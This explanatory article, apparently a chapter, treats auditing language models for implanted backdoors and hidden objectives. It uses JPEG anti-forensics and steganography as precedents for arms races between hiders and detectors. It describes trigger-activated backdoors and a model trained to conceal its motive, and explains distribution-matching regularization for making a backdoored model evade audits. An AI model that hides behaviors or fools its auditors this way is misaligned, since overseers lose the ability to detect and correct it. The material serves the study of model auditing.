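# Arms races between model auditors and training designed to hide implanted behaviors

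## What an auditor tests and what hiding means

A developer can train an AI model to have a hidden behavior, then train it further so that an inspection fails to find it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a language model with a harmless hidden behavior. The model handles ordinary requests normally and can discuss the Harry Potter books, but when a user writes in the tone of an obsessed fan, it answers with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the series. A tester who tried recipes, programming problems and a few questions about Hogwarts would have no reason to suspect anything.

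The Voldemort reply is an *implanted behavior*, which a trainer deliberately taught the model to perform and not to reveal. The input or condition that switches it on is its *trigger*, and a *clean input* is any input without the trigger. Security researchers call an implanted behavior that appears only with its trigger a *backdoor* or *trojan*. The Voldemort trigger combines a topic with a mood, while the "sleeper agent" models often used as test cases react to one fixed string. Some implanted behaviors have no trigger at all. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated judges that grade chatbots during training. The behavior appears throughout its answers, such as when it puts chocolate in savory recipes, and only the reason for it is hidden.

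### The two parties and what each can see

The *trainer* hides the implanted behavior, controls the data, the training objective and the optimization, and may well know how auditors work. Haselhorst and colleagues consider an adversary who knows the form of the detection method but not the particular prompts the auditor will use. The *auditor* receives the finished model and has to decide whether it carries an implanted behavior, usually with no hint about the trigger or what the behavior might be.

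This division of roles follows commercial practice. The US intelligence research program TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organizations get theirs from vendors or open repositories and see little or none of the training data, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). In experiments, researchers take both roles. One group makes a *model organism*, which is a model with a known flaw, and another group looks for the flaw. Because the flaw is known, the second group's answer can be graded.

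An auditor with *black-box* access sees only inputs and outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes passive evaluators, which draw test inputs from a fixed distribution, from adaptive ones, which choose each input based on earlier answers. *White-box* access adds the model's weights and internal activations. An auditor may also have the *base model* that the trainer fine-tuned to produce the suspect, a collection of models known to be clean, or some of the training data, and these can matter as much as the level of access. Marks and colleagues gave training data to some of their auditing teams and withheld it from one.

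Auditors can use roughly four kinds of evidence. The model's answers are the easiest to collect and the easiest for a trainer to prepare for. Marks and colleagues built a model whose answers readily revealed its motive until they trained it never to reveal it. Output probabilities are a second kind of evidence. A language model computes a probability for every candidate next word and then samples one. An auditor who can read these probabilities may notice that a suspicious word has gone from one chance in a million to one in a thousand, a change that a hundred sampled answers would probably not show.

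Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes an input. Haselhorst and colleagues read them at the last position of the prompt, before the model produces a word, so their audit does not have to wait for the model to misbehave. Weights are the fixed numbers that training sets. An auditor can quickly check them for statistical oddities without running the model, but Reese and colleagues report that these oddities become statistically insignificant in large models. Access to the weights also lets an auditor search backward from the model for an input that works as a trigger. In *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) attribute neural networks' vulnerability to trojan attacks to their complexity and opacity, noting that they contain large numbers of redundant neurons.

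An *audit signal* is any measurable quantity that differs between models with and without an implanted behavior. An auditor can't interpret a weight statistic of 4.7, for example, without knowing what clean models score.

### An audit as a statistical test

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), an account of a 2022 contest, presents the task in its simplest form, in which a detector takes an entire neural network as input and classifies it as trojaned or clean. The *detection rate* is the share of models with an implanted behavior that the detector flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of clean models that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because an auditor who flags every model has a perfect detection rate. The useful measure is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, called here the auditor's *advantage*. It is 0 for guessing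 and 1 for a perfect audit.

Even an auditor with a large advantage can raise mostly false alarms when trojans are rare. Half the networks in the contest's detection track carried trojans. Suppose instead that one model in a thousand on some public repository does, and that an audit detects 95% of trojaned models with a 5% false alarm rate. Among a thousand models, it will probably flag the trojaned one, along with about fifty that nobody tampered with. Models can also have similar weaknesses that nobody planted. The TrojAI teams found that ordinary training produces what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, accidental shortcuts such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. An auditor who finds one while searching for triggers has found a real weakness, but it is still a false alarm about the trainer, who didn't plant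 it.

How large the advantage can get depends on how different the evidence looks in the two cases. Let P be the probability distribution of the evidence when the model is clean, and Q its distribution when the model carries the implanted behavior. Whatever the auditor's method, it divides the possible observations into a set A that leads to a flag and a remainder that does not. The false alarm rate is then P(A) and the detection rate is Q(A). The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest gap of this kind that any set A can produce:

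TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible observations x. So the advantage can never exceed the total variation distance, more or less by definition. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, states the same fact from the side of the errors: for the best possible test, the false positive rate and the false negative rate add up to 1 − TV. That test is simple to describe. It flags the model whenever the observation is more probable under Q than under P. It does require knowing P and Q, which a real auditor knows only roughly, so real auditors do worse.

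Total variation is awkward to compute for many observations at once, as CMU's *Lecture Notes 27* point out, and statisticians often work with the *KL divergence* instead:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

This is the average, over observations drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under Q than under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it changes when P and Q trade places, a property that Canonne (2022) calls annoying. Its great convenience is that it adds up. For n independent observations the divergence is n times the divergence for one. Pinsker's inequality connects it to total variation, which gives the auditor's limit in full:

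detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D/2)

Suppose a clean model answers "yes" to some question half the time, and a model with an implanted bias answers "yes" 60% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.1. D is 0.02 nats, so √(D/2) is also 0.1. An auditor who sees a single answer and flags every "yes" gets a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 50%. That difference of 10 percentage points is the largest the limit allows, but the test is still close to useless.

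If the auditor collects 100 independent answers, D grows to 2 and the bound √(D/2) reaches 1. Two rates can never differ by more than 1, so the bound no longer protects the hider. Bretagnolle and Huber's inequality, set out in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), is sharper for large divergences. It gives a cap of √(1 − e^(−D)), which is 0.93 here and still allows the auditor a large advantage. Both bounds are upper limits that the auditor may not reach. The best rule in this example flags the model at 56 or more "yes" answers out of 100. It catches about 82% of biased models with a false alarm rate of about 14%, an advantage of nearly 0.7. At 400 answers the advantage passes 0.95.

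The trainer can respond by making the visible shift smaller. If the biased model says "yes" 51% of the time, D for one answer falls to 0.0002, and the cap after 100 answers is back at 0.1. The cap reaches 1 after 2/D answers, which is now 10,000. For small shifts, D shrinks with the square of the shift, so if the trainer makes the shift ten times smaller, the auditor needs a hundred times as many answers.

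An auditor who can read output probabilities sees the 51% in one query, without sampling noise. The auditor still doesn't know whether innocent models also drift by a percentage point, as they may after any harmless fine-tuning. P and Q now describe variation between models, and the suspect is a single draw from one of them, however many times the auditor queries it. Evidence from weights has the same limit, which is a large part of why the auditor's reference collection matters.

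Backdoors are different because there may be no shift to accumulate on clean inputs. Suppose the model's outputs match a clean model's exactly except when the trigger is present, and that a share ε of the auditor's queries contain the trigger. On those queries the two models may differ so much that the KL divergence is infinite and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound. Total variation still gives a tight bound, since a query can separate the models only if it contains the trigger. The total variation distance is at most ε for one query and at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m for m queries. Srivastava works this out for a trigger in 0.1% of queries. A passive evaluator needs 1,000 queries on average to encounter the trigger once, and 2,996 for a 95% chance of doing so. After 100 queries the evaluator's advantage is below 0.1, however extreme the implanted behavior is. These figures assume that triggers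 appear in ordinary test queries, but a trainer can make ε practically zero by choosing a long arbitrary string as the trigger.

White-box evidence offers a way around that barrier, and Srivastava also calculates how many samples are enough when an evaluator has it. He considers a probe, a device that reads the model's internals and guesses whether the trigger condition is active on a given input. He defines the probe's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, here counted over inputs. In his bound, the number of samples sufficient to estimate how much harm the model will do in use grows with one over the square of the probe's quality. A trainer who degrades that quality from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the sufficient number of samples by 81. In his result, the evaluator can also sample inputs from real deployment,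 where triggers may be common, but an auditor who works before release often has no such inputs.

### Training against the test

All of these limits tell the trainer the same thing: bring the suspect model's evidence close to a clean model's and the auditor's advantage shrinks, whatever the auditor does with it. *Distribution-matching regularization* turns this into a training objective. In its general form the trainer minimizes

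behavior loss + λ × distance from a clean model

The behavior loss is low when the model does what the trainer wants, which for a backdoor means producing the implanted behavior with the trigger and ordinary answers without it. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's outputs or activations move away from those of a clean model. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the behavior loss. At λ = 0 the trainer makes no attempt at hiding, while at a very large λ the total loss is lowest for a clean model, which has no implanted behavior to hide. Haselhorst and colleagues define the distance as the squared difference between the two models' activations, summed over the layers and averaged over a chosen set of inputs. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier used similarity penalties, for the 2022 contest, to pull their trojaned image classifiers toward the distribution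 of clean ones.

Whether the penalty protects the trainer from detection depends on what it measures and which inputs it covers. A penalty on output probabilities constrains every signal an auditor can compute from outputs on the covered inputs, but it constrains activations only indirectly. A penalty on activations over one set of prompts does not directly constrain activations on other prompts. On inputs that contain the trigger, the penalty conflicts with the loss term that trains the behavior, and the backdoor works only if that term outweighs the penalty.

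A family of distances in CMU's notes makes this more precise. Each distance uses a class F of functions of the evidence and equals the largest difference in average value between P and Q that any function in F shows. Each function in F is, in effect, a candidate audit signal. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the distance is total variation, and matching P and Q hides the model from everyone. But total variation is hard to estimate from samples, so practitioners work with narrower classes. A trainer who matches a clean model under a narrow class has suppressed the signals in that class and perhaps some similar ones. Unless P and Q are identical, some continuous function still has a different average under each. An auditor may not be able to find or compute that function, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether one can.

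Image forensics is a useful precedent because it has already been through several rounds of a similar arms race. Forgers learned to erase statistical traces, such as those left by JPEG compression, and analysts learned to detect the erasure. Its record shows how well particular ways of matching the statistics of unaltered images held up once analysts knew to look for them.

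## Erasing and recovering the traces of JPEG compression

Most digital cameras save photographs as JPEG files, which are smaller because the format discards detail viewers hardly notice. This loss leaves statistical traces that remain even if someone resaves the picture in an uncompressed format. *Anti-forensics of JPEG compression* (Stamm, Tjoa and colleagues, 2010) points out that an analyst can use a picture's compression history as evidence of manipulation, to learn about the camera, or to find forged regions. A forger who pastes a face into a photograph and wants it to pass as an untouched original therefore has a reason to remove the traces. The analyst then has to decide whether a seemingly uncompressed picture was ever a JPEG.

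### Rounded coefficients and block edges

JPEG cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses a formula called the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to rewrite each block as 64 numbers, the DCT coefficients. One coefficient represents the block's average brightness, and each of the others measures how strongly a particular pattern of light and dark waves appears in the block. JPEG divides every coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

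If the step is 10, a coefficient of 23 is divided to give 2.3, which rounds to 2. A program that later opens the file multiplies 2 by 10 and gets 20, as it does for every coefficient between 15 and 25. A picture of 512 by 384 pixels has 3,072 blocks, so an analyst can plot a histogram of 3,072 coefficients, taking the one at the same position in every block. For a picture that never went through JPEG, the histogram is a smooth hump around zero. After JPEG it looks like a comb, with teeth at 0, ±10, ±20 and so on.

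*Counter-Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2012) shows a comb of this kind for a quality setting of 60%. The gaps between its teeth are not quite empty, because opening the file also rounds the pixels to whole numbers, which slightly shifts the recalculated coefficients. These shifts are too small to fill the gaps, even for a step of 2.

JPEG also compresses each block separately, so the brightness jumps slightly at the block edges, and a heavily compressed picture looks tiled. A forger has to remove both these jumps, which *Image compression using anti-forensics method* (2013) calls the blocking artifact, and the comb, which it calls the quantization artifact.

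### Filling the gaps with noise

The erasure that Stamm and colleagues proposed relies on a regularity of natural photographs. At almost every position in the block, the coefficients roughly follow a Laplace distribution, a sharp symmetrical peak at zero:

f(x) = (λ/2) exp(−λ|x|)

A larger λ means a narrower peak. JPEG destroys the fine shape of this curve, but the eraser can still estimate λ from the heights of the comb's teeth. It then replaces each restored coefficient with a random value from the interval that JPEG had rounded to it, drawn according to the Laplace curve's probabilities within that interval. If λ is 0.1, a coefficient restored as 20 lands between 15 and 20 about 62% of the time and between 20 and 25 the other 38%, because the curve slopes downward there. This smooths the comb back into a hump. Forensic researchers call the added noise *dither*.

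Stamm and Liu (2011), in *Anti-Forensics of Digital Image Compression*, combined dither with a treatment for the block edges. The treatment smooths the jumps between blocks by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, then adds faint random noise.

Stamm and colleagues tested the dither on 244 pictures, using a detector that estimates the step sizes and flags a picture if any estimate is above 1. After the erasure, it flagged 4% of the pictures compressed at quality 90, 7% at quality 70 and 18% at quality 50. Böhme and Kirchner note that the publication gives neither the detection rate before the erasure, which they expect was close to 100%, nor the false alarm rate. Without the false alarm rate, the detector's performance at quality 50 could be anywhere from no better than guessing to catching almost one forgery in five with no false alarms.

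The evidence for the edge treatment was even narrower, because the test used only one measure of blockiness. In that test, the treatment hid even clearly noticeable compression and failed only at extreme settings such as quality 10. Böhme and Kirchner recall that people hiding messages in JPEG files had earlier tried to suppress blockiness by minimizing a single measure of it. Analysts easily detected the result once they switched to a different measure.

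### How analysts found the noise

Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011), in *Countering JPEG anti-forensics*, exposed the dither by recompressing the suspect picture at several quality settings and measuring the noise in each result. The method works because dither moves a coefficient only within its own rounding interval. Suppose JPEG restored two coefficients as 20 and the dither then moved them to 17.4 and 23.9. Recompressing the picture with a step of 10 returns both to 20 and removes the noise. With a step of 7 they become 14 and 21, and much of the noise remains. The noise therefore drops abruptly at the original quality setting, whereas a picture that never went through JPEG shows no such drop.

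On a large set of images, the method detected 97% of the forged ones and accurately estimated the original quality setting, which the forger had meant to hide. Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2013), in *Revealing the trace of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics*, reported an average accuracy of 93% for a detector that works with any JPEG step sizes, and above 99% when they excluded nearly lossless compression. Nearly lossless compression uses tiny steps, so the eraser adds hardly any noise for the detector to find.

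Lai and Böhme (2011) noticed that the eraser's estimate of λ sometimes has no solution. In a heavily compressed picture, all the coefficients for some fine wave pattern may round to zero, so the width of the curve can't be estimated from them. Lai and Böhme built a detector for this case, repaired the eraser by filling in the missing estimates, and then defeated their own repair with a technique called *calibration*. They tested all of this on two sets of 800 uncompressed grayscale pictures.

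Calibration comes from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in ordinary files. The analyst crops a few rows and columns of pixels off the picture to shift the 8-by-8 grid, then recalculates the coefficients. If the picture has been through JPEG compression, the new blocks straddle the old edges and the variances of the fine-detail coefficients change; otherwise they change little. The cropped picture thus gives an analyst who lacks the original an approximate substitute for comparison.

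### A better eraser and its price

Dither damages the picture. Suppose the original coefficients are spread evenly over an interval of width 10. JPEG's rounding then causes a mean squared error of 10²/12, or about 8.3. Because the original value is lost, the eraser replaces it with an independent random draw from the same interval, which raises the mean squared error to 10²/6, twice as much. Engineers usually measure picture quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB) on which doubling the squared error lowers the ratio by 3 dB. Singh (2019), in *Double compressed doctored image anti-forensics with statistical forensics analysis*, measured an average loss of 4 dB from the dither alone and 7 dB from the dither with edge smoothing.

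A forger can choose the noise more carefully to protect the picture's appearance. Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011), in *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics*, tested a version of the dither optimized for how people perceive images and found that it did not completely conceal the forgery. They concluded that such methods are "bound to leave characteristic traces", which was a broad claim to base on one family of erasing methods. The same team later looked for the limits of the detectors. *Detectability-quality trade-off in JPEG counter-forensics* (Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro, 2014) describes an improved attack that removes noise from the picture after dithering.

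Fan and colleagues (2014) published the most thorough redesign of that period in *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality*. Their eraser first smooths the block edges, which also recovers some information about the original coefficients. It uses this information to adapt the noise to each part of the picture instead of drawing it blindly from the interval. It then adjusts the histogram while keeping the visible damage as small as possible, smooths the picture again, and applies a "de-calibration" step that changes the picture until the calibration detector's reading looks normal. Fan and colleagues knew the published detectors and optimized against what they measure, much as a trainer might add a penalty for a known audit signal.

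In his thesis, Singh describes a de-calibration step of this kind. It stops once the reading falls below a threshold chosen at random from the readings of uncompressed pictures, rather than pushing the reading as low as possible. This precaution is sensible because a forgery can look too authentic. Böhme and Kirchner describe an attack that recreates the regular color pattern a camera sensor leaves in a photograph. All 1,000 test pictures passed the detector's threshold, but their readings tended to be higher than those of real photographs, which an analyst could treat as suspicious.

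Singh compared the erasers on UCID, a public collection of 1,338 uncompressed photographs, 778 of which he kept for testing. He reports each detector's error, which is the average of its false alarm rate and its miss rate at the best threshold. An error of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The analyst's advantage is 1 minus twice the error.

| What the forger did after JPEG compression | Picture quality (dB) | Advantage of a step-size estimator | Advantage of the noise detector of Valenzise and colleagues | Advantage of Lai and Böhme's calibration detector |
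|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Dither | 33.1 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Dither and edge smoothing | 30.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Eraser of Fan and colleagues | 35.2 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Singh's own eraser | 35.9 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Dither weakens the step-size estimator, which looks for the kind of trace dither was designed to remove, but barely affects the other two detectors. Edge smoothing makes the calibration detector nearly useless but badly degrades the picture. The high accuracies from 2011 therefore apply to dither alone and are little guide to how well the detectors would catch a forger who does more than add dither. Fan and colleagues' eraser evades all three detectors better than the older combination does, and its picture quality is about 5 dB higher, so much of the early loss in quality came from crude methods.

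Singh tested seven detectors, and the best had an advantage of only 0.26 against the eraser of Fan and colleagues. Singh was testing rivals to his own method, so the last row warrants some caution. His table also lists an error of 0.08 for his own eraser against one block-edge detector, which would mean the detector nearly always catches it. This is probably a copying mistake, because the number matches, to four digits, the same detector's reading on a single test picture elsewhere in the thesis.

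Singh's eraser still trades some picture quality for concealment, and he varied the setting that controls the balance. On one standard test picture, a block-edge detector gave a reading of 299 after plain JPEG compression. The reading fell to 10.8 at the setting that gave the best picture and 5.7 at the one that concealed most, and the two settings differed in quality by about a tenth of a decibel. By then, computing time was the larger drawback. For a small picture, dithering took 0.04 seconds on his computer, the method of Fan and colleagues took 59 seconds, and his own took at least three and a half minutes, which is still quick enough for a forger who needs only one convincing picture.

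### Relations between coefficients

The histograms so far each describe one coefficient position. A forger can match all of them and still get the relations between coefficients wrong. Suppose that in genuine pictures a certain coefficient is either 17 or 23, equally often, and its neighbor always has the same value. JPEG with a step of 10 turns both into 20. An eraser that uses the correct histogram changes each 20 independently into 17 or 23 with equal probability. Each coefficient's histogram then has a total variation distance of 0 from that of genuine pictures. But the two values now differ in half of the pairs, which never happens in a genuine picture, so the distance between the distributions of pairs is 0.5.

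Neighboring DCT coefficients in real images are correlated, both within a block and at the same position in adjacent blocks. Li, Luo and Huang (2012) found that dithering inevitably destroys some of this correlation. Their detector measures the correlation and identified about 99% of dithered pictures from the UCID image database.

Statisticians call a histogram of single values a first-order statistic and a histogram of pairs a second-order statistic. In 2019, when erasers were already good at fooling first-order tests, Singh and Singh built a detector from second-order statistics in *Counter JPEG Anti-Forensic Approach Based on the Second-Order Statistical Analysis*. It recompresses the suspect picture at qualities from 50 to 95, subtracts each result from the original, and keeps the difference image in which noise stands out most. It then builds co-occurrence matrices, which count how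 often a coefficient of value a sits next to one of value b. Singh's thesis describes eight of these matrices, covering four directions for neighbors within a block and four for neighbors across blocks. Each has 81 entries because it covers only the values from −4 to 4, where most of the changes occur. In an uncompressed picture, the 648 numbers form a fairly smooth sequence. After an erasure the sequence oscillates, and a trained classifier uses the oscillation to detect the erasure.

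Singh and Singh report that the detector remains very effective against erasers on both UCID and a second collection, BOSSBase. They look for noise along the picture's diagonals, where it is most pronounced. Singh suggests that this is because most erasers smooth the picture only horizontally and vertically. His own eraser also smooths diagonally, so this part of the signal depends on how a forger chooses to smooth the picture.

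In 2021, Kumar, Singh and colleagues presented a closely related detector in *Digital Image Forensic Approach to Counter the JPEG Anti-Forensic Attacks*. It uses transition probabilities, meaning how likely each value is given the value next to it, and it also detected compression after an erasure on both collections. The approach also works for changes in contrast. Increasing a picture's contrast leaves peaks and gaps in its brightness histogram, which a forger can smooth away with noise. *Second-Order Statistics Analysis to Cope With Contrast Enhancement Counter-Forensics* (2015) describes a detector that still finds the manipulation by using co-occurrence matrices.

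A forger can also try to match pairs of coefficients, but the 64 coefficients in one block already form 2,016 pairs, and there are also pairs across blocks and groups of three. Changing a coefficient to repair one relation disturbs every other relation involving it. The analyst needs only one relation that the forger missed, but has to find it and know how much it varies among untampered pictures.

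### Learned erasers and detectors

Since then, forgers have been able to use a generative adversarial network instead of choosing the statistics themselves. Two networks are trained against each other, one to alter JPEG pictures and the other to distinguish the results from uncompressed pictures. The first learns to suppress whatever differences the second can detect, and these may involve relations among many coefficients at once.

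Tang, Chen and Li (2025) trained an eraser of this kind in *融合残差块和注意力机制的 JPEG 压缩反取证*, a Chinese paper on erasing JPEG traces, and tested it against four forensic detectors at JPEG qualities 25, 50 and 75. They report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen processed picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. All the values were close to or below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

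A forger wants a value near 0.5. If the value is well below that, the detector rates forgeries as less suspicious than genuine pictures, and an analyst who knows this can reverse the verdict. The gains in picture quality are now small at low quality settings. Tang and colleagues' eraser improved the signal-to-noise ratio over the closest of four earlier erasers by 0.07% at quality 25 and 0.19% at quality 50, though by almost 3% at quality 75.

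Machine learning has also revived old attacks. *Deep Image Restoration For Image Anti-Forensics* (2024) applies restoration networks to images that a forger has compressed, blurred or made noisy to hide tampering. The networks restore much of the lost quality, and the restored images still evade two leading forgery detectors.

Analysts can train networks as well. In experiments on images compressed twice with JPEG, a detector trained on the most powerful known attacks also performed well against a much wider variety of attacks. An eraser's success against existing detectors therefore doesn't show that it would defeat new ones. The four detectors in Tang and colleagues' experiment failed, but a new detector trained on their eraser's output might succeed. The side that moves last has a considerable advantage when it can train on samples of the other side's work.

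JPEG AI, a compression format that uses neural networks, became an international standard in February 2025. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2025) found that it leaves artifacts closely resembling those in AI-generated images and in pictures pasted together from several sources. A detector can therefore flag an ordinary photograph because it was saved in the new format. An analyst who wants to keep the old false alarm rate has to require stronger evidence before flagging a picture, and will miss more forgeries as a result.

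## Matching statistics in steganography, camera fingerprints and generated images

Dither smoothed the histograms of JPEG pictures, but analysts detected it by measuring something else. The same pattern had appeared a decade earlier in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files. A longer message generally requires more changes to the file, so researchers ask how many bits a sender can hide before an analyst, whom they call the *warden*, can tell altered files from unaltered ones.

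### A perfect histogram with visible edges

A simple way to hide a message in a JPEG file is to overwrite the lowest bits of the whole-number coefficients it stores. This turns some 2s into 3s and some 3s into 2s, but never a 3 into a 4. If a picture has 1,000 coefficients equal to 2 and 600 equal to 3, writing a random message into all of them leaves about 800 of each. In 1999 Andreas Westfeld published a test that checks for pairs of neighboring values with suspiciously even counts.

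Niels Provos responded in 2001 with a version of his program OutGuess that restores the histogram exactly. If the message occupies half of the coefficients in the example, the counts become about 900 and 700. OutGuess then changes 100 of the unused 3s into 2s, which restores the counts to 1,000 and 600, and Westfeld's test no longer detects the message. This correction raises the number of changed coefficients from about 400 to about 500. OutGuess must also reserve some coefficients for it, so a message can occupy at most three quarters of the coefficients in this pair.

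In *Attacking the OutGuess*, Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea (2002) detected messages hidden with OutGuess by measuring blockiness, the size of the brightness jumps at block edges. Changing a coefficient alters its own block but not the neighboring ones, so each change tends to enlarge these jumps. The changes that repair the histogram enlarge them further.

The attack also estimates the length of the message. The analyst writes a new full-length message into the suspect picture and measures how much the blockiness rises. The rise is smaller if the picture already contains a message, because the new changes partly reverse the old ones. The analyst calibrates by using a cropped copy of the picture to estimate the rise for a clean original. Suppose the blockiness would rise by 100 units in a clean picture and by 60 in one already filled to capacity. A rise of 80 then suggests a message of about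 half the maximum length.

Analysts also defeated a later scheme for JPEG files. According to *Feature-Based Steganalysis for JPEG Images*, it evaded a detector meant to catch any hiding method, but was easy to detect with a single number, the calibrated blockiness of the picture.

### Security as a distance between distributions

Cachin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defined what a sender would have to match to be safe from every such test. Let P be the probability distribution of innocent files and Q the distribution of files with hidden messages. A hiding method is ε-secure if

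D(P‖Q) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. Both distributions describe whole files, so matching the histogram, as OutGuess does, is not enough to bring the divergence to zero.

Cachin puts the innocent distribution first, the reverse of the order used earlier for audits. With this order, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a share e^(−ε) of hidden messages, which is 98% at ε = 0.02.

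To use the definition directly, a sender must know the distribution of innocent files, which nobody knows for photographs. But when the innocent files come from a generative model, the sender can calculate their probabilities. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2023), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, showed how to achieve perfect security in Cachin's sense in that setting. The guarantee depends on the warden expecting that model's output.

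### HUGO and the BOSS contest

Senders who use photographs have to replace the true distribution with a model of it. HUGO, a method introduced in 2010, uses a model with more than ten million features, which count how often particular differences between neighboring pixels occur together. A code can represent the same message by many different sets of pixel changes, and HUGO chooses the set that changes a weighted sum of these features least. It mostly changes pixels in textured or noisy areas, where a change is hard to detect statistically.

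A warden would struggle to train a classifier on ten million features because that takes a huge number of example pictures, while the sender only has to calculate how much each possible change would alter those features. *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography* reports that, in tests on a standard image collection, HUGO hid messages seven times as long as LSB matching did at the same level of security. LSB matching is an older method that hides each bit by randomly raising or lowering a pixel's brightness by one, without regard to the surroundings.

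HUGO's designers then helped organize a public contest to break it. The contest, called BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System), ran from September 2010 to January 2011. Contestants received 1,000 grayscale pictures and had to decide which contained messages. About half did, and each message was about 13 kilobytes, or 0.4 bits per pixel. The winning team classified 80.3% of the pictures correctly, an advantage of about 0.6. This was far better than guessing but well short of the near-certain detection of OutGuess.

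The winners used tens of thousands of features, a small fraction of HUGO's ten million, but theirs were more varied. HUGO's model covered differences between adjacent pixels, while the winners predicted each pixel from several neighbors in various ways and studied the errors. *Steganalysis of content adaptive steganography in spatial domain* describes the winning attack and also discusses whether hiding in textured areas helps a sender when the warden can identify those areas.

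In *On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to Incomplete Cover Model*, Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub (2011) examined HUGO and another steganographic method. They found that even a very large cover model does not guarantee protection from simple attacks, and that a sender who optimizes against an incomplete model can become easier to detect. A trainer who penalizes a long list of known audit signals runs the same risk of making the implanted behavior easier to detect.

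The contest was also harder for the analysts than ordinary laboratory tests, because some of the pictures came from a camera missing from the training collection. A classifier could mistake that camera's characteristics for signs of a hidden message. An auditor has the same difficulty when the clean reference models differ in origin from the suspect model.

### The square-root law

A sender who can't match the distribution perfectly can still hide a short message. The square-root law describes how short it has to be. Suppose that one bit per pixel is equally often 0 and 1 in innocent pictures, and that the sender changes a share s of the pixels from 0 to 1. The probability of a 1 is then 0.5 + s, and the divergence for one pixel is about 2s² nats. For n independent pixels it is

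D ≈ 2ns²

By the KL bound, a sender who wants to limit the warden's advantage to 0.1 has to keep D at or below 0.02. The sender can therefore change at most a 0.1/√n share of the pixels, or 0.1√n pixels in total. That allows 10 changes in a picture of 10,000 pixels and 100 in a picture of a million, so a picture 100 times as large allows only 10 times as many changes.

If the sender keeps changing one pixel in a thousand, the larger picture has 1,000 changes. The divergence rises to 2 nats, and the warden's best test has an advantage of nearly 0.7. In still larger pictures, the share of messages the warden misses falls exponentially toward zero.

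Researchers conjectured the square root law in 2005 for messages spread over many files and first proved a version in 2006. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) extended the reasoning to a single file and tested it on digital images with three real hiding methods and four detection methods. The results closely followed the law. The law applies only to imperfect methods. A perfectly secure method adds no divergence that could accumulate across pixels, so the safe message can grow in proportion to the file.

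Senders who can choose among their pictures can safely hide more from actual detectors than the square-root law predicts. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, studied a sender who has a detector and puts most of the message into the pictures to which it responds least. In earlier experiments with up to 16,000 pictures, where the warden used the same detector, the safe message size grew roughly as n^0.85 for n pictures. A collection a hundred times as large could then hold about 50 times as much, compared with 10 times under the square-root law.

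The reason appears to be that some pictures hardly change the detector's output even when full of hidden data. In the mathematical model, the sender fills the least responsive pictures completely and leaves the others alone. If the share of pictures whose squared response is below x grows as x^b for small x, the length of the safe message grows as n^(1/(1+b)). A smaller b means more pictures with almost no response. The observed exponent of 0.85 corresponds to b = 0.18, while b = 1 would give 0.5. The pictures are safe only from detectors that respond weakly to them, and another detector might respond strongly.

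Dworetzky and Fridrich therefore gave the warden a different detector from the sender's. Whichever side had the better detector, the message that could be sent safely was generally smaller and grew more slowly with the number of pictures. The loss depended on how the sender spread the message, and a sender who completely filled a few pictures was very sensitive to the mismatch. The result favors an auditor who keeps some measurements private, since a trainer can't find what a test misses without a good copy of it.

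### Copying a camera's fingerprint

In steganography, the sender tries to make an image pass as any innocent photographer's. A forger who wants to blame a particular person has to imitate that person's camera, which analysts can identify by its sensor. Small manufacturing differences make some pixels respond to light slightly more than others, a pattern forensic researchers call *photo-response non-uniformity*. In every photograph, a pixel that is 1% too sensitive records 101 instead of 100, and 202 instead of 200.

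To extract the pattern, an analyst takes several dozen photographs from the camera and subtracts a smoothed copy of each one from the original. The result, called the *residual*, contains the sensor pattern along with random noise and some fine detail from the scene. Averaging N residuals preserves the pattern and shrinks the rest by a factor of about √N, and this average is the camera's fingerprint. The analyst then measures the correlation between the fingerprint and the residual of a questioned photograph, adjusting for the pattern being stronger in brighter areas.

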